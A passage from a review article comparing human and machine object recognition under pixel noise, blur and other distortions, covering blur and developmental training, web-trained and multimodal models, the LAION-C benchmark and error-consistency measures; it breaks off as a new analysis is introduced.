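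- In the weak-blur training, 69% of the pictures were sharp and most of the others only slightly blurred. The proportions came from recordings of people's eyes while they walked about, made a sandwich or ordered coffee.
- In the strong-blur training, the researchers used five levels equally often, from no blur to a standard deviation of 8 pixels, to represent the decline in sharpness away from the centre of gaze.

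They tested the networks on 19 distortions, the 15 in ImageNet-C and four more, and found significant improvements on 14. Strong-blur training made the networks much more accurate on images with Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, although they had never trained on noise. It also helped with elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression and kinds of blur they had not trained on. It did not help with snow, frost, fog, spatter, brightness, saturation or low contrast.

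This is good evidence that an observer can become robust to pixel noise without having seen any. Training on blur pushes a network towards relying on coarse detail, which pixel noise disrupts less. People could have learned to cope with artificial noise in the same way, which further weakens the case for an inborn ability. The strong-blur networks also matched human brain responses to objects in noise better than standard networks did.

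However, it is uncertain how much blur people learn from. Weak-blur training, which imitates everyday focusing errors, helped with all 19 distortions, but often less than strong-blur training did. Strong-blur training treats the coarse view from the corner of the eye as a separate, labelled blurred photograph. People usually turn their eyes towards an object that interests them, so this training may overstate how much they learn about objects from such views.

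### Networks with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see blurred outlines, little colour and only strong contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training pictures. In their main version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life, so training takes 150 passes.

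Blur is strongest at the beginning. An acuity of 20/600, thirty times worse than normal, corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Colours start as greys and gradually become stronger. To imitate poor contrast vision, the program splits each picture into waves and deletes those with a power below

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the simulated age in months. β sets the threshold at birth and λ sets how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and C = 0, for example, every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power disappears. Fine waves are usually weak, so this removes much of the fine texture, but it also removes weak coarse waves that blur would leave.

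At the highest severities, a ResNet-50 trained this way was about twice as accurate as a standard one on pictures with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with other faults, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. It had trained on blur, but not on noise, rain or snow. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, the training lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 63.0% to 58.7%. Lu and colleagues compared the network with people only on blurred pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether it reaches human accuracy in noise.

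Lu and colleagues trained networks with one change at a time to find out which mattered. Limited contrast vision helped with most distortions. Blur or reduced colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise or weather.

The finding about noise seems to contradict Jang and Tong, whose blur-trained networks became much more robust to noise, perhaps because those networks saw blurred pictures until the end of training, while the blur in the developmental training fades as the simulated child grows up. In earlier work, Jang and Tong found that networks trained on pictures that went from blurry to clear soon lost the ability to recognize blurry objects. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) likewise reports that mixing blurred and sharp pictures worked best, while going from blurred to sharp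 was "not very beneficial". Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so limited contrast may have helped more than blur partly because it lasted longer.

Lu and colleagues did find an advantage for presenting the simulated ages in their natural order. When they shuffled the ages, the network relied less on shape. But this comparison measured shape bias, which Mummadi and colleagues found to be a poor guide to robustness, so it doesn't show that seeing poorly at first helps with noise more than seeing poorly from time to time.

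These networks also learned from labelled photographs, which infants don't have. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, avoided labels by training networks to give similar responses to neighbouring frames of a video that moves around an object. Over the course of training, the frames went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. This also improved recognition of distorted pictures, so the benefit of poor early images does not depend on labels.

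### Separating experience from inheritance

Experiments with networks can show that training on poor images is enough to produce some robustness, but not that people needed such images to become robust. Inheritance and experience could also work together. Huber and colleagues point out that animals have to recognize food and predators in darkness, rain and fog without first seeing billions of images. Evolution may therefore have favoured brains that learn a great deal from few images. The brain may also add to its own training by recombining memories in dreams. If so, the number of images a child has seen would underestimate how many the child has learned from.

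*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) discusses children born blind who gained sight years later, when surgeons removed their cataracts. Their eyes had continued to mature, so they began with sharper vision than a newborn's and reached normal colour sensitivity within days. They thus skipped much of the usual period of poor vision. They have difficulty recognizing faces and judging how the parts of a face are arranged, which fits the idea that poor early vision teaches people to combine information over larger areas. But their years without useful sight could also have caused these difficulties, and these tasks don't measure recognition in noise.

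Researchers can control early experience much more closely in animals than in people. For *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues raised newborn chicks in chambers that contained a single object and trained networks on images from a simulation of the same chambers. A similar experiment could vary how much blur or noise the chicks see before their first test. If chicks that had never seen noise recognized objects in it as well as chicks that had, practice with noise could not explain their robustness.

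## Have models trained on web-scale data closed the gap?

The networks in the early experiments learned from ImageNet's mostly clear photographs. By 2021, several laboratories had trained vision models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models. The best were more accurate than people on most distortions, including uniform noise. Researchers have since argued about whether these models became better at handling anything unfamiliar or simply trained on noisy pictures, which are common on the web.

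### The 2021 comparison

Ninety people completed 85,120 trials with 17 sets of pictures. Twelve sets contained the distortions from the 2018 experiments. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. As before, people saw each picture only briefly.

Geirhos and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over all 17 sets, leaving out undistorted pictures and every level of distortion at which people averaged below 20%. In uniform noise, this excluded the widths 0, 0.6 and 0.9, so no model could score well just by recognizing objects in noise where people see almost nothing.

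| Model | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| BiT-M, smallest version | 14 million | 65.4% |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 version | 940 million | 67.7% |
| SimCLR, widest version | 1.3 million, without labels | 67.7% |
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 70.8% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
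| Noisy Student | 300 million, labelled by another network | 82.9% |

ViT-L did slightly better than people overall, and Noisy Student did much better. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and all three versions of the eidolon distortion. People remained ahead on blur, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

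### What made the models more robust?

The amount of training data had the clearest effect. ResNet-50 scored 55.9% after training on ImageNet and 67.7% after training on 940 million images. BiT-M, a similar model, reached 65.4% with 14 million, so about four fifths of the gain came with the first tenfold increase. That fraction is approximate because their developers also trained the three models differently. In a regression over all 52 models, training on more than ImageNet strongly predicted accuracy, while the difference between transformers and convolutional networks was not significant on its own.

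SimCLR did as well as the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures, although it trained only on ImageNet. It is self-supervised, meaning it learns without labels. Its training makes two altered copies of each photograph and adjusts the network to respond to both the same way. Among the eight self-supervised models, the three versions of SimCLR did best in uniform noise, at low contrast and on pictures reduced to their fine detail.

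Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary labels were just as robust as SimCLR when their pictures were altered in the same way, so SimCLR's learning objective was not the reason for its robustness. The alterations were random cropping, flipping, colour changes and Gaussian blur, none of which adds noise. Blur may have been the useful one, since Jang and Tong later found that training on blur alone made networks much more accurate in pixel noise. Size also helped. The widest SimCLR scored 67.7%, while the narrowest, which is as wide as an ordinary ResNet-50, scored 59.6%.

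Large training sets don't help every network equally. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. A version built on a vision transformer did well, but one built on ResNet-50 did fairly poorly on almost every distortion. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether CLIP did well because it had learned from better labels than ImageNet's, about 6% of which are wrong. They had CLIP relabel the ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this network was no more robust than the standard one.

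### Why noise and blur are no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C can test how a model handles unfamiliar distortions only if the model has not trained on them. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly had not, but in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on web pictures have. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar distortions from all four ImageNet-C groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults). A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect practice with the same distortions.

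The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how heavy their noise is. Grain in web photographs is usually much weaker than the noise used to compare the early networks with people. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised the problem in 2021. They thought CLIP had probably trained on many grey and low-contrast pictures, but few or no eidolons.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web:

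- Mosaic replaces each square of a grid with a small photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- Geometric shapes covers 62% to 93% of the object with squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers 66% to 92% of the object with small square patches from other photographs.
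- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

They applied each distortion at five levels to ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad categories, such as ball, butterfly and snake. To check that the new pictures differ more than ImageNet-C does from the web pictures in LAION, they compared the collections using features from a CLIP model. The distance to LAION was about 70 for the new benchmark and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim, though not conclusively, because a heavier distortion would increase the distance even if it were of a familiar kind.

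### People and models on the new distortions

Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The models were therefore compared with people who had time to look around the picture.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. "Best classifier" is the highest score among the 16 image classifiers for which they list full results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal language models, which take in text and pictures and answer in words.

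| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |

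The best person was slightly ahead of the best classifier on Mosaic, level with it on Glitched and slightly behind on Vertical lines. At the heaviest level of Vertical lines, people still beat every model. On the other three distortions, the best classifier was 18 to 41 points ahead of the best person.

Small differences in this table mean little. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the distortions, so "best person" is the best of about six people. With 300 trials each, the standard error of one person's score is nearly three points. Picking the best classifier separately for each distortion also favours the models.

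Comparing people with a single model is fairer. EVA02, a vision transformer, averaged 63.3% on the Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical lines distortions, compared with 55.1% for the average person and 22.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These distortions disrupt texture and edges throughout the picture, which should make them hard for a network that relies on small patches. EVA02's result is the study's best evidence that modern models can cope with distortions they have not trained on.

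The models' large leads on Stickers and Geometric shapes are less convincing. At the heavier levels, the object is almost entirely hidden, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models guess it from bits of the background. EVA02 and its relative EVA also learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, a task similar to recognizing an object covered in stickers.

The individual scores support this for Stickers. BEiT-v2, another model that learned by filling in hidden patches, scored 43.8%, while no classifier trained in other ways exceeded 24.6%. But on Geometric shapes, BEiT-v2 scored only 11.8%, about half the ImageNet ResNet-50's score. So its training helped with square patches from other photographs but not with circles and stars, much as noise training in 2018 helped with one kind of pixel noise but not another.

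Models pretrained on more pictures did not always score higher. The two EVA models had the highest overall scores, 67.5% and 66.8%, after pretraining on 30 and 38 million pictures. A vision transformer pretrained on two billion web pictures scored 57.3%.

### How much would direct training help?

Some pictures in the benchmark look impossible to recognize, so a low score could mean that the distortion destroyed the information needed to name the object. To rule this out, Li and colleagues took the transformer pretrained on two billion pictures and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied.

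| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The distorted images still contained most of the information needed to recognize the objects. At the heaviest level of Vertical lines, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19% to 90%. Li and colleagues meant the fine-tuning only as a check on the benchmark. They advise against training on the six distortions to make a model more robust, and they think the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people don't use.

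The result also shows how much exposure to a distortion can change a score. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical lines, the model averaged 55% before fine-tuning, the same as the average person, and 90% afterwards. A model trained on a distortion can look far more robust than people who have not trained on it, without being any better with new distortions. This makes it hard to infer general robustness from web-trained models' scores in noise or blur.

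### Comparing the whole range of noise

The large online study by Shen and colleagues was less favourable to the models than the 2021 comparison. It included CLIP and a ResNeXt trained on 940 million pictures, both of which Geirhos and colleagues had also tested, and newer models such as DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned without labels. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

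Instead of using a few fixed levels, Shen and colleagues drew the strength of the distortion at random. Along their scale of lost visible information, from 0 to 1, they fitted a smooth accuracy curve to the people's answers and another to each model's. Their index of how well a model matches people is

index = 1 − A_lead / A_human

Here A_human is the area under the human curve, and A_lead is the area between the two curves where the human curve is higher than the model's. The index reaches 1 only if the model is at least as accurate as people at every noise level, because higher accuracy at some levels does not offset lower accuracy at others.

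In an invented example, people average 80% over the whole range. A model is 2 points worse than people over the first four fifths of the range and 20 points better over the last fifth. It averages 82.4%, so it beats people overall, but its index is 1 − 0.016/0.80 = 0.98.

No model reached 1 in Gaussian or uniform noise. In Gaussian noise, the best three exceeded human accuracy only above about 0.85 on the scale, where people can hardly recognize anything, and mostly by tiny margins. The gap was largest for blur, one of the distortions on which people were still ahead in 2021. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 came closest to people, ahead of CLIP and the ResNeXt.

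The stricter standard explains part of the disagreement with the 2021 study, but probably not all of it. The 2021 scores excluded the heaviest noise, where the later study's models did best compared with people. The online participants' screens were uncontrolled, which may also have raised human accuracy. The later study left out Noisy Student, the most accurate model of 2021.

Apart from the problem of exposure, the later study found that ImageNet-C covers mild Gaussian noise poorly. Shen and colleagues divided their scale into 40 steps. ImageNet-C's pictures covered 44% of the steps for Gaussian noise, and almost none in the milder half, while the study's own pictures covered 87%. These gaps can change which model looks better. In Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs beat one also trained on the originals when tested on ImageNet-C, but lost to it over the full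 range.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often an observer gives the same answer to a picture with and without the distortion. On this measure, the three best models beat people over the whole range of Gaussian noise. But no participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human score is based on answers from different people, while each model's score is based on answers from the same network. This puts people at a disadvantage, especially in mild noise, where the models could otherwise lead by only a little.

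A more favourable result comes from a test with noise in one band of detail at a time. Subramanian and colleagues had found that such noise disturbed networks over a wider range of detail than it did people. In the conference abstract *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) report that many newer models now outperform people in this kind of noise. They credit altered training pictures, large image collections and larger models, but give no accuracy figures, so the size of the lead and the noise levels at which it occurs are unclear.

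### Multimodal language models in noise

Most current vision systems answer questions about a picture instead of choosing from a list of labels. A vision encoder, often one related to CLIP, turns the picture into features, and a language model uses these features and the question to produce an answer. Recent tests of these systems on noisy images give very different results, mainly because the tests use different noise levels and tasks.

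*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten hosted models on computer-drawn scenes that pose problems in geometry and physics. The images had added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15, 25 or 40, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. At a standard deviation of 40, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 62.4% to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5, the largest drop of the ten models.

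This is mild noise, less than half as strong as the level of 100 at which people still did well in Dodge and Karam's pilot test. The task also limits how much accuracy a model can lose. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question earns a fair score, and four of the models were within 13 points of that score on clean pictures. The small losses therefore show that these models tolerate mild noise, but are little evidence of how they would do at the levels where the performance of earlier networks and people diverged.

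Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) gave open models a harder test in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*. They added noise in the style of ImageNet-C, at its highest severity, to the images in several question-answering benchmarks. In ImageNet-C, this means Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 97 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the results for two models before any special training against noise.

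| Task | LLaVA with CLIP, clean | In noise | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | In noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with pictures (ScienceQA) | 69.5% | 68.2% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 87.0% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 72.9% |
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 76.7% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 58.8% |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 46.1% | 35.0% | 81.8% | 34.1% |
| Reading charts (ChartQA) | 18.1% | 13.2% | 83.0% | 23.4% |

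Both models lost the least on science questions, some of which a model can probably answer from the question text alone. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 48 points on reading text and 60 on charts. Pixel noise easily hides small letters, so people would presumably lose accuracy on these tasks too. Without human results, we can't tell how much of the loss is avoidable.

Questions about photographs are closer to the older object tests. On these questions, Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate than LLaVA with clean pictures but about 11 points less accurate with noisy ones. One possible reason is the size at which the models process pictures. This version of LLaVA shrinks larger pictures to 336 pixels wide, which removes some of the noise. Qwen2.5-VL can process pictures at close to their original size, which helps it read small text but keeps more of the noise.

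Noise also hurt Qwen2.5-VL's score on these questions more than any of the other three groups of distortions. The model scored 58.8% with noise, 65.7% with blur, 69.9% with digital faults and 73.3% with artificial bad weather. So at least one multimodal model still has the particular weakness to pixel noise that Dodge and Karam found in the networks of the 2010s.

Parikh and colleagues tried a new form of noise training. They disturbed the features that pass from the vision encoder to the language model and trained the model to recover the clean ones. On GQA, another collection of questions about photographs, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on pictures with pixel noise from 47.3% to 53.7%. But accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 60.2% to 64.6%, so the loss caused by noise shrank by only 2 points, from 12.9 to 10.9.

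Another attempt had even less effect. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connected a newer encoder, DINOv3, to LLaVA and tested it on GQA with noise, blur, compression and changes in exposure. Adding a module meant to restore the clean features lowered the average score from 58.99 to 58.82. Retraining the connection between the encoder and the language model on clean and distorted pictures raised it to 59.74. In a related setup, extra training on clean pictures alone produced about two thirds of a similarly small gain.

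None of these tests of multimodal models in noise includes people, but the benchmark of Li and colleagues compares people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. Both models scored well above the average person on Geometric shapes and Luminance checkerboard, but below on Mosaic and Glitched, where an observer has to ignore misleading details and combine what remains. When GPT-4o got a Stickers image wrong, it typically named something in the stickers.

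Newer multimodal models can still have this kind of trouble. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses displays without added noise in which an observer has to combine local cues to recognize a larger form. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0%. Two people is a very small sample, but the average for all participants across all 120 items was almost the same, at 66.4%. In one family of items, however, the best model did better than people, scoring 88% compared with their 71%.

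### General robustness or exposure?

The 2021 results suggest that exposure alone doesn't explain which distortions web-trained models handle well. People beat the models on blurred photographs, sketches and silhouettes, although all three are common on the web. The best models beat people on eidolons, which are almost certainly absent from it. The comparison is imperfect because people have had long practice with blur too, and exposure could have helped the models with blur without bringing them up to human accuracy.

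The results on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical lines are harder to attribute to exposure. Models with little or no training on such pictures did about as well as people who had 2.5 seconds to look, and much better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Newer training has therefore produced some robustness that carries over to unfamiliar distortions. This robustness is still far from complete, since training one of these models on 336,000 pictures with the right distortions improved it by 35 points.

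Pixel noise falls between the two cases. Light grain is common in web photographs, so the models have trained on some noise. But the heavier noise in the Tübingen experiments, added to greyscale pictures reduced to 30% of their original contrast, must be rare on the web. Recognizing objects in it well probably requires some transfer from milder noise or from other distortions such as blur.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing noisy and grainy pictures from a web collection, training one model on the rest and another on an equally large sample of the full collection, and comparing both with people across the full range of noise levels. None of these studies did this. Until someone does, a web-trained model's accuracy on noisy images is weak evidence of how well it would recognize objects under a distortion absent from its training data.

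## Do models that match human accuracy also make human-like errors?

Two observers can each name 80% of a set of pictures correctly without ever failing on the same picture. So matching human accuracy on noisy images doesn't show that a network recognizes objects the way people do. If it does, it should at least tend to fail on the pictures that people find hard.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. For every picture, they record only whether each observer was right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on this share of the pictures:

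c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the share that both get right by chance, and the second is the share that both get wrong. Error consistency, κ, compares this with c_obs, the share on which they actually agree:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right on 80% of the pictures, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of the pictures by chance (0.64 + 0.04). If this actually happens on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 pictures, they both get eight wrong, instead of the four expected by chance. κ is 1 if two observers err on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

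Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more concrete meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the pictures and judges the rest independently. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied, a quarter in the example.

A high κ is only limited evidence that two observers share a strategy. The formula counts them as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck. Even identical answers could come from different methods, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider consistent errors necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. A low κ in heavy noise is also hard to interpret, because two people who see in exactly the same way will still disagree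 when both have to guess.

### Models agree mostly with each other

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with ten people on the 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The average κ was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people and 0.080 between AlexNet and people. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers modelled on the visual cortex, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so it made much the same errors as an ordinary network despite its brain-like design.

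The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues shows how much the training pictures matter. The table gives κ between a standard ResNet-50 and four other networks:

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
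| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

VGG-16 and the transformer differ from ResNet-50 in design but were trained on the same photographs, and they made many of the same errors as ResNet-50. A second ResNet-50, trained on different pictures, was less consistent with the first, though only slightly less on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks all find the same shortcuts in ImageNet, which are features that predict the label there but not in other kinds of pictures. A network limited to small patches can't use all of these shortcuts, which would explain its lower scores.

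Training on more pictures brought some models closer to people, but not in step with their accuracy. These are averages over all 17 sets of pictures:

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M, smallest version | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
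| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 version | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but its errors were less consistent with people's than those of the standard ResNet-50. Strong adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people (κ) from 0.178 to 0.240 but lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1%. Still, in a regression over all 52 models, training on data beyond ImageNet predicted a higher κ.

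These averages combine two patterns. On the five sets where people were still ahead, such as sketches and blur, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On sketches, some models trained on large collections agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. These sets include uniform noise, where models had overtaken people in accuracy.

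### How far can one trust the scores?

Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever one observer makes no errors, however the other one does. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* concludes that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. In many conditions of the 2021 comparison, the accuracies of models and people were so far apart that κ had to be low whichever images they got wrong. People's accuracies were closer to each other, so κ between people could be higher.

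This problem also affects Li and colleagues' comparison on six artificial distortions, where κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models and other pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models outperform people by using different strategies, and that better performance now indicates "less human-like" vision.

Differences in accuracy alone may explain some of the low κ scores. On Luminance checkerboard, people averaged 53.1% and the best classifier 98.6%. Even if people had misclassified every picture the classifier did, the two would have agreed on only 54.5% of the pictures, compared with the 53.0% expected by chance. κ could therefore not exceed about 0.03. On Mosaic, where the best classifier was only slightly more accurate than people, κ could have exceeded 0.9.

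Other scores may be too high. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a list of all the human answers. If they did not separate the levels of distortion, κ would be higher simply because people and models both find mild distortions easier than heavy ones. Two observers who get 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 10% of heavily distorted ones right, with unrelated errors at each level, would have a κ of 0.64 over both levels. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating κ within each level. Li and colleagues also had only one human answer per picture, so they could not measure how consistent people were with each other. Their results give little sign that models have become more human-like, but they don't establish that models have become less so.

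κ also requires a lot of data. To find out how much it varies by chance, Klein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the trials, allowing the same trial to come up more than once, and recalculated κ each time. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. That is roughly the whole difference between human-human and human-model consistency in the 2021 study, where each condition had 160 to 640 pictures.

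Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores steadier, and the difference between people and models remained after the reanalysis. The ranking of the models was less certain, since every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. For example, the difference between 0.208 and 0.211 in the table above is not meaningful. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

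Recent results vary. Across several types and levels of distortion, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that people are more consistent with each other than almost any model is with people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how people and models group parts into larger shapes, reports a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest frontier models, higher than the average of 0.489 between two people.

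A model that fails mainly on the pictures most people find hard can agree with each person better than another person would, because individual people also make errors that few others make. But greater accuracy does not guarantee this agreement. SigLIP, a vision model that was more accurate than people, had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of people who got each picture right, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.81. Frontier models can make human-like errors in a grouping task, but these results don't show whether they also do so on noisy images.

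### How much noise can each picture bear?

Measuring the most noise at which an observer can still recognize a picture gives more information than recording whether the observer got it right. Jang and colleagues measured this threshold in their second experiment, in which 20 people named 800 pictures that gradually emerged from pixel noise. They then compared the average human threshold for each picture with the thresholds of two copies of VGG-19, one trained on clean and noisy pictures and the other trained for equally long on clean pictures only.

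The noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with human thresholds at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for the standard network. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in human thresholds between pictures that each network accounted for, about 28% and 6%. Each comparison left out about a tenth of the pictures, some because the network could not recognize them reliably even without noise.

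Jang and colleagues split the 20 people into random halves and found that the two groups' average thresholds correlated at 0.94. This is a demanding standard for a single network, because averaging over ten people removes most individual differences. If all participants were about equally reliable, the correlation would be roughly 0.61 between two individuals and 0.77 between one person and the average of the others. The noise-trained network therefore still predicted human thresholds less well than a typical participant would have.

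Noise training clearly made the network's difficulty ranking more like people's. But any competent observer, whatever method it uses, should recognize a large, high-contrast object through more noise than a small, faint one. Some of the improvement may therefore mean only that the network had become good enough for visibility to limit it, as it limits people. Predicting difficulty from each object's size and contrast alone would be a useful baseline for this test.

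### Image regions and brain responses

After naming each object, people used the mouse to paint over the parts of the picture that had helped them. For the networks, Jang and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's answer and divides the credit for it among the units of each layer and finally among the pixels. They compared the human and network maps by their correlation and their overlap, the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in either.

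At a signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR) of 0.8 or more, both networks relied on much the same regions as people. In heavier noise, only the noise-trained network did. This suggests that it still found the relevant part of the object, while the standard network was responding to something else. The comparison gives little evidence of how people or the network used that part, because two observers who both find a cat's head will have similar maps even if one uses its outline and the other its fur. People may also be wrong about what helped them.

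The brain experiment compares responses in people's brains with responses in the networks. Eight people viewed 16 photographs in a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnet allows detailed measurements. Each photograph appeared without noise, in pixel noise and in cloud-like noise, making 48 pictures. For each visual area, Jang and colleagues correlated the responses to every pair of pictures, 1,128 pairs in all. They did the same for each network layer and then correlated the two sets of similarities. This method tests whether pictures that produce similar responses in the brain also do so in the network, so individual network units don't have to be matched to brain cells.

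The noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard one from layer 4 on. From that layer, its match with the early visual areas stayed high through the convolutional layers and fell sharply in the last three layers. Its match with the higher areas that respond to objects stayed high or rose in those last layers. The network's order of processing thus roughly resembles the brain's.

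However, two thirds of the pictures contained noise. If noise overwhelms the standard network, its responses to all the noisy pictures will be similar, unlike those of a brain that can still tell the objects apart. The better match could therefore reflect robustness in general. Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks support this reading. They were not trained on noise, but they also matched brain responses to noisy objects better than standard networks did.

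### Which categories do people and networks confuse?

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared the kinds of mistakes that people and networks make. They reanalysed about 168,000 human trials from the 2018 and 2021 Tübingen studies, together with the answers of 18 networks. For each observer and level of distortion, they tabulated how often pictures from each of the 16 categories received each of the 16 answers.

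Their method comes from rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to study data compression. The theory describes how much information a system has to pass on to keep distortion below a given limit. "Distortion" here means how bad the system's errors are, not a change to the image. In this case, the rate is the information that an answer gives about the true category, which is at most 4 bits for 16 equally common categories.

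The analysis has three steps:

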